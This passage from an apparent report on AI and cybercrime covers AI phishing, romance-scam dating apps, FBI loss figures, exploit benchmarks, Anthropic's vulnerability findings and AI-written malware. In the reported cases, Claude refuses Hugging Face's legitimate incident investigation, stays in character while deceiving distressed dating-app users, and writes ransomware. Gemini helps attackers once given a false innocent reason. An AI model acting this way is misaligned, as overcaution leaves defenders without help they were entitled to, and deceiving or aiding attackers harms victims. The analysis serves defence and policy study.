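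Anderljung and Hazell also thought it would help if recipients could identify AI-written text. The OpenAI detector they cite caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Even a perfect detector would not distinguish phishing from honest email today, because so many honest people write their emails with AI.

### Scams run as conversations

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship before asking for anything. Over seven days, participants exchanged messages with a human partner and an AI partner, both following the same instructions. In a final survey, participants said they trusted the AI partner significantly more and felt more connected to it. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests or approaches, compared with 18% of the humans'.

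This result is more worrying than the click rates because it concerns the part of a scam that seemed most to need a person. It is weaker evidence about losses, since agreeing to a request in an experiment is a much smaller step than transferring one's savings. Professional scammers might also do better than the human partners in the study. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) adds that popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues in this research.

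Anthropic found a similar operation on its own service in April 2026. An app studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and was using Claude to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user.

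About a quarter of the profiles were real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. This helped convince users that the other profiles were real too. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send, and a third model produced images for the profiles. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more.

The dating apps are a hard case for the definition of a scam. Some companies openly sell conversation with an AI companion, and many customers enjoy it. These apps also sold conversation, with no need for a fake emergency or investment at the end. They were fraudulent because they claimed that users were talking to people, but no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic observes that the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary roleplay or companion app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic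 sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

Anthropic banned the accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio used. It describes the case as similar to one from 2025, in which someone ran a service that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers.

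Other criminals use AI to build the shops and websites that fraud depends on. A suspected affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters used Claude while developing an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the victims' addresses. The shop's web address imitated the French national police's, apparently as branding rather than to fool anyone. Spies also automate phishing as one stage of longer intrusions, which a later section covers.

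### Cloned voices and the official count

With a cloned voice, a fraudster can pose as a chief executive who needs an urgent payment, or as a grandchild who has been in an accident. The evidence is thinner than for email, since neither phishing experiment tested voices. Heiding and colleagues list them as a subject for future study. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles victims' complaints about internet crime, puts 2025 losses to "distress" scams, which imitate a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. The video call with imitation co-workers mentioned earlier cost one company about five times as much, so a yearly total may depend heavily on a few large cases.

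The same report is the first in which the FBI counts complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
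| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10 million | $216 million | 4.8% |
| All crimes, including others | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.)

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that all look different and to make videos of celebrities recommending a scheme. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the complaints mentioning AI but reported 39% of the losses.

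These figures almost certainly understate how often criminals use AI. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the FBI itself suggests that many don't. Only 803 of 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing mentioned AI, which seems low given how cheap and convincing automated emails have become. The figures could either overstate or understate the harm that AI has added. A complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam would have failed without it. For example, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest type of fraud in the report, and they already use trafficked people as forced labour to talk to victims. The FBI also has only one year of data, so it can't yet show a trend.

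### Defences

AI can also help catch phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It flagged about 97% of the phishing emails, including every one that their own system had sent to the volunteers, and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the emails sent to the volunteers, so the choice of model matters. The researchers put the cost of this screening at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails.

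The low rate of false alarms is less certain than it looks, because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten, too many for workplace use, would still have a 15% chance of passing all 18. The result is still encouraging compared with an ordinary spam filter. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one.

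Czybik and colleagues assume that some people will always click, so they focus mainly on limiting the damage. They recommend requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password, giving each account access only to what its owner needs, and dividing up networks so that an intruder can't move around freely. They also recommend training that covers personalised emails, though they acknowledge that studies disagree about how well training works. The old advice to watch for urgent demands may need updating, because recipients of the personalised emails said in a survey that they had felt little pressure to click, though only 19 people in the whole experiment completed it.

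Their advice to publish fewer personal details is harder to support from their own data, since the people with the most public information clicked least. That may reflect the weakness of the small models, and if so, the advice would be more useful against better ones.

Most of these measures protect accounts and networks. They do little for someone who spends weeks talking to a supposed friend and then willingly sends money, which is how the largest losses in the FBI's figures occur. To limit those losses, someone has to reach the victim before the next payment. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its programme against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

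## Finding software vulnerabilities

The frauds in the previous section depend on deceiving somebody. An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program may be able to break into thousands of computers without deceiving anyone, but must first build a working exploit for the flaw, and many flaws never yield one. Finding flaws and building exploits are separate skills, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, calls vulnerability discovery and exploit development.

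Who already knows about the flaw also matters. A zero-day is a flaw with no patch yet, while an N-day has been patched by the maker but remains on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the update. An attacker who uses an N-day doesn't have to discover the flaw. It usually has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities (a CVE), and if the program is open-source, meaning that anyone can read its code, the patch shows which lines the maker changed.

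### Why most searches serve both sides

A successful search gives whoever runs it much the same result, a description of the flaw and usually an input that triggers it. The software's maintainer needs these to write a patch, and an attacker needs them to start on an exploit.

Building the exploit is dual-use as well. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that defenders use exploits to judge how serious a flaw is and to check whether other protections would stop an attack. A working exploit also proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

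Only the last steps are clearly offensive or defensive. An attacker runs the exploit on a stranger's server, and a defender writes the patch. But even the patch helps attackers looking for N-days, which are vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed.

### What the benchmarks count

Three benchmarks dominate the discussion, and all three use flaws that somebody had already found.

| | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
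|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507, from 188 projects | 898, in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel | 41, in Chrome's JavaScript engine |
| What the agent receives about the flaw | A description | A description and an input that triggers it | A description and the patch |
| What counts as success | A crash that the patched version doesn't suffer | Running code without permission, by means of this flaw | How many of 16 steps towards full control the agent reaches |
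| Standard defences | Not part of the test | Off in the main results | On |

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of finding vulnerabilities. Models' scores on it rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But the task is narrower than finding vulnerabilities. The agent reads a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it, which is much easier than finding a flaw that nobody has described.

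CyberGym is also nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The maximum is often below 100% because some problems are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects that unclear instructions lower scores further, because they don't specify that the agent must use the described flaw, and leading models can crash the program in over 95% of cases if any crash counts. Other early tests were small or used puzzles with artificial flaws in short programs. Cybench, for example, has only 40 tasks, and Mythos Preview solves essentially all of them.

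ExploitGym is a harder test, in which the agent must prove success by retrieving a secret it could read only by running code it has no permission to run. A second AI agent then checks the record to confirm that the first used the intended flaw and not an easier one. With safeguards off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models succeeded on at most 15 each.

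These shares look low partly because many of the flaws can't be exploited in this way at all. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% probably can be, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly 27% of the exploitable flaws. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, by 22 to 12. Turning on the standard defences cut success rates substantially, but not to zero.

The cost figures may matter more to a criminal. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an estimated $34.55 each on average, so with the failures included, a working exploit cost:

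898 × $34.55 ÷ 120 ≈ $259

By the same calculation, an exploit from GPT-5.4 cost about $423. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and stopped after an average of 14 minutes. It may have been giving up or declining the work, so its score may not reflect capability alone.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that a single pass or fail hides how far a model got. They instead measure progress in 16 steps, from executing the faulty code, through crashing the program, to gaining full control. Programs check each step, rather than an AI judge. The target is also unusually tough. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws against the current version of the engine.

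The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 gained full control, on one flaw and only when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. Because the agents have the patch, the experiment directly tests N-day attacks.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

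Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index to compare models over time. It then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

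Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development seems sound, although the interval is wide, so "seven months" is a rough figure. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, but Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

Discovery is harder to judge because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The nearest substitutes also test exploitation. One contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract that Anthropic tried.

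Epoch AI therefore looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations published. In April 2026 the number was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to search for such flaws, and a much larger search with an older model might have found many of the same ones. The security company Aisle claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

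More capable models have come out since. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development, according to Anthropic. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed by November, so the scores from May are best read as a minimum for what the strongest models can do in December 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April it began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software used the model to search their own code. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

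Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own software without publishing details. They can follow the other half of the project, in which Anthropic itself searches open-source software and reports what it finds. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have patched it.

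On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything Claude suspected, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 directly, in 680 projects |
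| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer has released a fix, though users may not have installed it |

The 94.2% rate applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so it may not hold for the other 31,590. "Valid" also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code.

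Much of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a bug. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had been reported by that route. Maintainers will already know about some of the remaining 4,147, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they lack the capacity to report.

The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched is rising slowly. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported in 281 projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. By November they had patched 12%. In May, Anthropic explained the low share by saying that most of the reports were recent, that it had probably missed some fixes released without an announcement, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. Now that more time has passed,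 the recency of the reports is a less convincing explanation, and it seems more likely that maintainers are overloaded.

### 629 patches or 217?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in the subject, but its count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The figure of 629 comes from the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a small German website, compares the two figures and criticises VulnCheck for using only the lower one.

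*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 4,866 reported, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. Both sources therefore seem to cover the same findings, and about 412 that the dashboard counts as patched must still be marked "reported" in the ledger.

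Deliberate delay could explain only about half of this gap. By convention, a finder publishes the details of a flaw about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it, and Anthropic may not mark an entry as fixed before then. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found the same mismatch in early September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. All 421 were more than 45 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger still showed only 217. The other half of the gap may be entries that nobody has updated, or Anthropic may use a stricter test for "fixed". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed".

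The 629 figure is probably closer to the number of flaws maintainers have repaired, and the 217 figure to the number outsiders can confirm in the ledger. Dividing either figure by the 37,966 candidates, as in VulnCheck's summary, isn't very informative because nobody had reported most of those candidates to a maintainer.

Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of its own findings. VulnCheck also appears to misread the sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry.

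Claude's severity ratings look less reliable than its bug reports. Among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some of that gap would appear even if Claude's ratings were unbiased, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe and so selects some that Claude has overrated. Maintainers still receive many reports that seem urgent but turn out not to be.

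By 9 November VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. Even without Glasswing, security teams would be busy with the roughly 300 CVEs published each day. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 and treats this as evidence against the warnings that came with Mythos Preview. But Glasswing aims to get flaws patched before anyone attacks them, so its success would also keep that number low.

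### What happened to curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. It is also among the most heavily checked software in the world, which makes it a hard test for a new tool. In May, Mythos Preview produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. After checking them, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity.

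In November curl received a much larger batch, after joining a service through which Anthropic sends volunteers' projects its findings without human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdict of the maintainers, whom he leads, on all 45 reports:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

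Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real defects, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. The 11% is far below Anthropic's 94.2%, apparently because the maintainers agreed that the code was defective but not that most of the defects endangered anyone. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. Many of the defects would be of little use to an attacker because they need a combination of settings that nobody is likely to use.

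AI finds serious flaws as well as trivial ones. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the same service, reported the most serious curl flaw since 2023. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Aisle's engineers and their AI tools have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group.

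In February, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because so many described flaws that an AI had made up. By spring, these false reports had nearly disappeared, and accurate ones began arriving faster than people could handle them. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026 describes about ten new reports a day, each of which can take hours or days to assess.

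The slide deck *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) includes an example from the company Contrast Security. Scanning one business application with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000 in labour, some 400 times as much as the scan.

### Who gains when searching becomes cheap?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for flaws. The hopeful argument is that defenders can find and remove flaws before attackers find them, because defenders have the code first and may get early access to the best models. The argument's weakness is that after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch and everybody who uses the software has to install it.

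It is largely true that attackers and defenders can both search for flaws, at least in open-source code. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan, someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems. People now often find the same flaw independently. VulnCheck describes a case in which Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Those finders were all defenders, but attackers running a similar search would not have reported what they found. Anthropic's restrictions on its strongest models, discussed in a later section, make the two sides less equal in building exploits than in finding flaws.

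Searching for vulnerabilities before attackers do has worked best for organisations that own the code, such as Mozilla, which could fix what it found without waiting for anyone else. Other businesses used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own software. By comparison, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them during Glasswing's first weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers for patches. Delays in patching also reduce the benefit of finding flaws first.

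An invented example shows how much the wait matters. Suppose that attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding a particular flaw. If it stays open for *n* weeks after a defender finds it, the probability that an attacker also finds it in that time is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding an unpatched flaw, they have a 23% chance of finding it within 13 weeks, or about 90 days. If better AI doubles the weekly chance to 4%, the 13-week chance rises to 41%, and defenders would have to patch the flaw within about six weeks to bring the risk back to 23%. So if AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, users are worse off unless patching speeds up too.

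The patching record for open-source software is poor so far. Maintainers had released fixes for one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched. Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search and verifies every finding first, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. However, it worked with only 15 projects, and Anthropic has been unable to do such careful checking fast enough.

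More AI could relieve some of this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August. Those credits pay for computing, but curl is short of people. Stenberg found some of the AI's proposed patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

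Users need to install a patch before attackers can use it to build an attack. ExploitBench shows that by spring 2026 the strongest model could turn many published patches for a well-defended program into working attacks. Attackers who didn't find the flaw themselves can then target anyone who hasn't installed the update. Similarly, whenever curl's maintainers publish fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for related mistakes that the fixes missed.

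### Shorter periods of secrecy

Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainer privately and, if no patch appears, publishes it after 90 days. Anthropic follows this rule. The private period makes sense if an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. As attackers independently find the same flaws more often, secrecy protects users less and mostly delays warning them.

curl has gone furthest in shortening it. Since 26 October, its maintainers have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. They still handle more serious flaws privately, but over 90% of reports in recent years fell below that level. In the posts collected in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, his blog's security archive, Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use these minor flaws before a corrected version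 comes out. He saw no other way for the team to cope.

Publishing a flaw sooner helps only if it gets the flaw repaired sooner. Publication may bring a lot of help to a project with many capable users, but for a neglected project it may only show attackers where to look. The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for companies that can repair their own code and update their customers' machines automatically, and weakest for software that few people maintain and devices that nobody updates. Over the longer term, defenders may have the advantage everywhere because developers can search new code for flaws before releasing it, but this won't fix flawed software already in use.

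### Known misuse

Evidence of misuse is scarce because criminals don't publish figures on the vulnerabilities they find. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a group that used Claude to produce exploits. Anthropic found no such misuse of its Mythos-class models, so the group presumably used a less capable one. As with the report's other cases, it is unclear how much Claude helped.

The two exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list are even weaker evidence. Anthropic had found both, but the attackers could have learned of them from the published patches, and VulnCheck reports no evidence that they used AI.

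### When no patch can be ready in 90 days

The disclosure rules assume that a flaw is in a particular program, whose maintainer can repair it within weeks. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December 2026, describes a discovery that doesn't fit this assumption. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government before making the announcement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

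A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that relies on it, however well programmers wrote the code. No single maintainer can fix it with a patch, so the owners of all those products have to switch to a different method, which can take years. Even after the switch, an eavesdropper who has stored old encrypted messages may still be able to read them.

Publishing the details would therefore help attackers long before most users could protect themselves. Withholding them is also risky, because two companies made discoveries of this kind separately and others could do the same. Since neither has named an algorithm, outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weakness. The announcement may also encourage others to search by showing that there is something to find.

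The companies compromised by revealing that the problem exists and what to do about it, but not the method of attack. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. Other organisations can make the same move without knowing the method, but they can't work out which of their systems are most exposed, and they have to trust the companies and a few governments that there is time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can count on such discoveries staying with a few labs or a single country.

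## Writing malicious code

An exploit lets an attacker into a computer but usually earns them nothing by itself. To lock a company's files or copy its documents, they also need a program called malicious code, or malware. Malware doesn't always need an exploit, because many victims install it themselves, believing it to be something else.

Code is malicious because of its purpose. A way round a password check is a vulnerability if a programmer leaves it by accident, but malicious code if they leave it deliberately to use later, even if the two programs are identical. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, warn that attackers could hide new flaws in patches they offer to overworked maintainers. In the research they cite, automated defences detected only about 62% of such attacks.

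### When testers and criminals run the same program

Defining malware by its author's intent works well for ransomware but badly for penetration-testing tools. In November 2026, for example, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for penetration testing, against organisations in finance, healthcare, government and other sectors since at least August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Because the program is the same whoever runs it, it makes more sense to judge each use by whether the target's owner agreed to it.

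Governments have also found it hard to define such software by what it does. A 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to its list of controlled goods. According to Happe and colleagues, researchers and software companies objected that the rule would hinder routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and a narrower version allowed for legitimate security work.

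An AI company has even less information, because it often sees only a request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how a group linked to China asked Google's model Gemini for help attacking a system. Gemini refused, but it helped after the group gave a false but innocent reason for asking. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from someone whose reason was true. Sellers' descriptions of their own products are no more reliable. One seller of ransomware described it as "for educational and research use only" while advertising it on criminal forums.

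Sometimes a company can recognise the customer instead. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes four accounts that a North Korean malware group opened in October 2024. The group used internet addresses that other companies had linked to it, and Anthropic's automated checks banned two accounts before anyone had sent a prompt. The group abandoned the other two.

### AI as author, component and maintainer

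The best-documented case of AI-written malware involves a ransomware seller based in the UK, who had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200 for different packages. Claude wrote the code, including the encryption, and later versions became more sophisticated as the seller kept asking for changes. Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently could not have built or repaired the difficult parts without AI. It banned the account and added ways to detect malware that people upload or generate.

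Anthropic was well placed to see what Claude contributed, since the work took place on its own service. The conclusion that the seller couldn't have written the ransomware alone is an inference, because people who can program also ask for help. The report is strong evidence that AI wrote ransomware for someone who put it up for sale, but much weaker evidence that the ransomware harmed anyone, because the report doesn't identify any buyers or victims.

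Some malware uses AI as a component, sending requests to a model while the malware runs on the victim's computer. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group, using such a program against Ukraine. The program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, prompted an open-weight model to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, then ran whatever commands the model returned. Google had not previously seen malware query a model in a live operation.

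The malware clearly used AI, because the program itself contains the requests. It is less clear what the attackers gained, since a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. Relying on an AI service also created a new risk for them. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, notes that the malware's traffic to the service was one of the few reliable ways to detect it. The company running the service can also cut off access.

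PROMPTSTEAL was one of five malware families with new AI features that Google listed in November 2025. Three had appeared in real operations and two were experimental. As Google describes them, only two of those three relied on a model, while the third had an AI feature aimed at security products that use AI. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a later example, PROMPTSPY, an Android program that relies on Gemini to work out how to operate the phone. Google said it had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

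Attackers also use AI for the more mundane work of maintaining their code. According to the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, UNC795, a group based in China, consulted Gemini several days a week, partly to fix faults in its code. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules, but the group kept coming back, presumably because much of what it wanted looked like ordinary programming. Google could follow this activity in its own records, which sometimes also contain details of an attacker's operation. When an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a faulty script, the script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

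A model can be both a component of a malicious program and its maintainer. PROMPTFLUX, one of the two experimental programs on Google's 2025 list, calls Gemini to rewrite the program's code, and one version does this every hour. The samples Google examined had some unfinished features, and Google judged that the program could not yet break into anything.

### How strong the evidence is

An AI company's records or a prompt stored inside malware can show directly that somebody used AI, but investigators often have only the finished code and must judge from its style. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's exploit that contained textbook-like explanations and a severity score that an AI model had apparently made up. Google had high confidence that a model had helped, though it didn't believe the model was Gemini. Google found similar explanatory comments in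 CANFAIL, malware that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations.

Such traces are good evidence of AI use, but their absence means little because an attacker can delete a comment in seconds. Investigators who rely on style will therefore tend to catch attackers who were careless about removing them.

Timing can also connect a program to its author. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing it. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which suggested to Anthropic that the malware may have been in use. The developer could also have uploaded it to check whether antivirus programs recognised it.

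Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *FragBench*, graded 35 cyber incidents by the evidence that the attackers had used AI:

| Evidence of AI use | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Directly observed, in an AI company's records or in malware that called a model | 18 |
| Inferred by a security company | 4 |
| Unconfirmed | 5 |
| None claimed | 8 |

Mehta and colleagues looked for incidents in which AI was likely, then added the last eight to test their method on attacks where nobody had claimed AI was used. The 18 incidents therefore don't mean that half of all cyberattacks involve AI. About half of the 18 are mainly fraud, phishing or propaganda rather than malware.

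Of the five entries graded "unconfirmed", two are general statistics about phishing and fake identities, and a third is the market for criminal chatbots. The other two are PROMPTFLUX and a proof of concept called MalTerminal. Both were built to call a model, but nobody had seen an attacker deploy them. Mehta and colleagues built their benchmark from 24 of the incidents and raised these two programs to "inferred", which gave 13 observed, five inferred and six unconfirmed incidents.

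Even when misuse is described as "directly observed", outsiders often have to trust an AI company's account of its own records. PROMPTSTEAL is stronger evidence than most because outsiders can examine the program, and Ukraine's national cyber response team reported it separately, under the name LAMEHUG. Criminals' own records can help too. Sophos reports that leaked chats from a ransomware group called The Gentlemen support other signs that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in developing its tools.

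### What the tests measure

In Anthropic's test of coding requests, described earlier, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious ones. That rate can describe very different levels of protection. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each, so the model failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 runs. Perhaps it always went along with the same six requests and never with the other 55. An attacker who wanted one of the six would then get help at the first attempt, and asking again would gain the others nothing. Or perhaps every request had the same 9.7% chance of getting through. In that case, the probability that someone who asked ten times would succeed at least once is:

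1 − 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 64%

Mehta and colleagues stress that tests scoring one request at a time also miss harm that appears only when the requests are combined, because each part of a malicious project can look harmless on its own.

Wrongful refusals were rare in Anthropic's test, at under 2%, but they can come at a bad moment. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in summer 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate. Happe and colleagues report that its cybersecurity safeguards made it refuse, so the staff switched to an open-weight model, as an attacker could also have done.

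A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether the code would have worked. Testers have to run the code on an isolated machine to find out, much as ExploitGym does with exploits. A lot of AI-written attack code fails. Markovic reports that Google's November 2026 findings include a large number of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't".

How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what the person does next. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 requests for malware and refuses 903. Four in five of the people it refuses get their code elsewhere, so about 181 give up. If only 3% of their programs would have reached a victim's computer, the refusals prevent about five infections. The figure could be even lower, since the people who give up first are probably the least capable.

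The North Korean group is a real example. Anthropic shut it out completely, which is better than any refusal rate, but the group carried on without Claude and developed new malware. Outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims of its campaign. Refusals can still help by drawing a company's attention to an account. Several of the groups in Google's reports triggered Gemini's safety responses, and Google later disabled their accounts and other assets.

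### Does AI lower the skill needed?

Happe and colleagues argue that using or developing attack tools now takes much less skill, and Sophos says that AI increases the number of capable attackers at the lower end of the skill range. Google seems to hold a similar view, judging by Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). The ransomware seller is an example of this trend.

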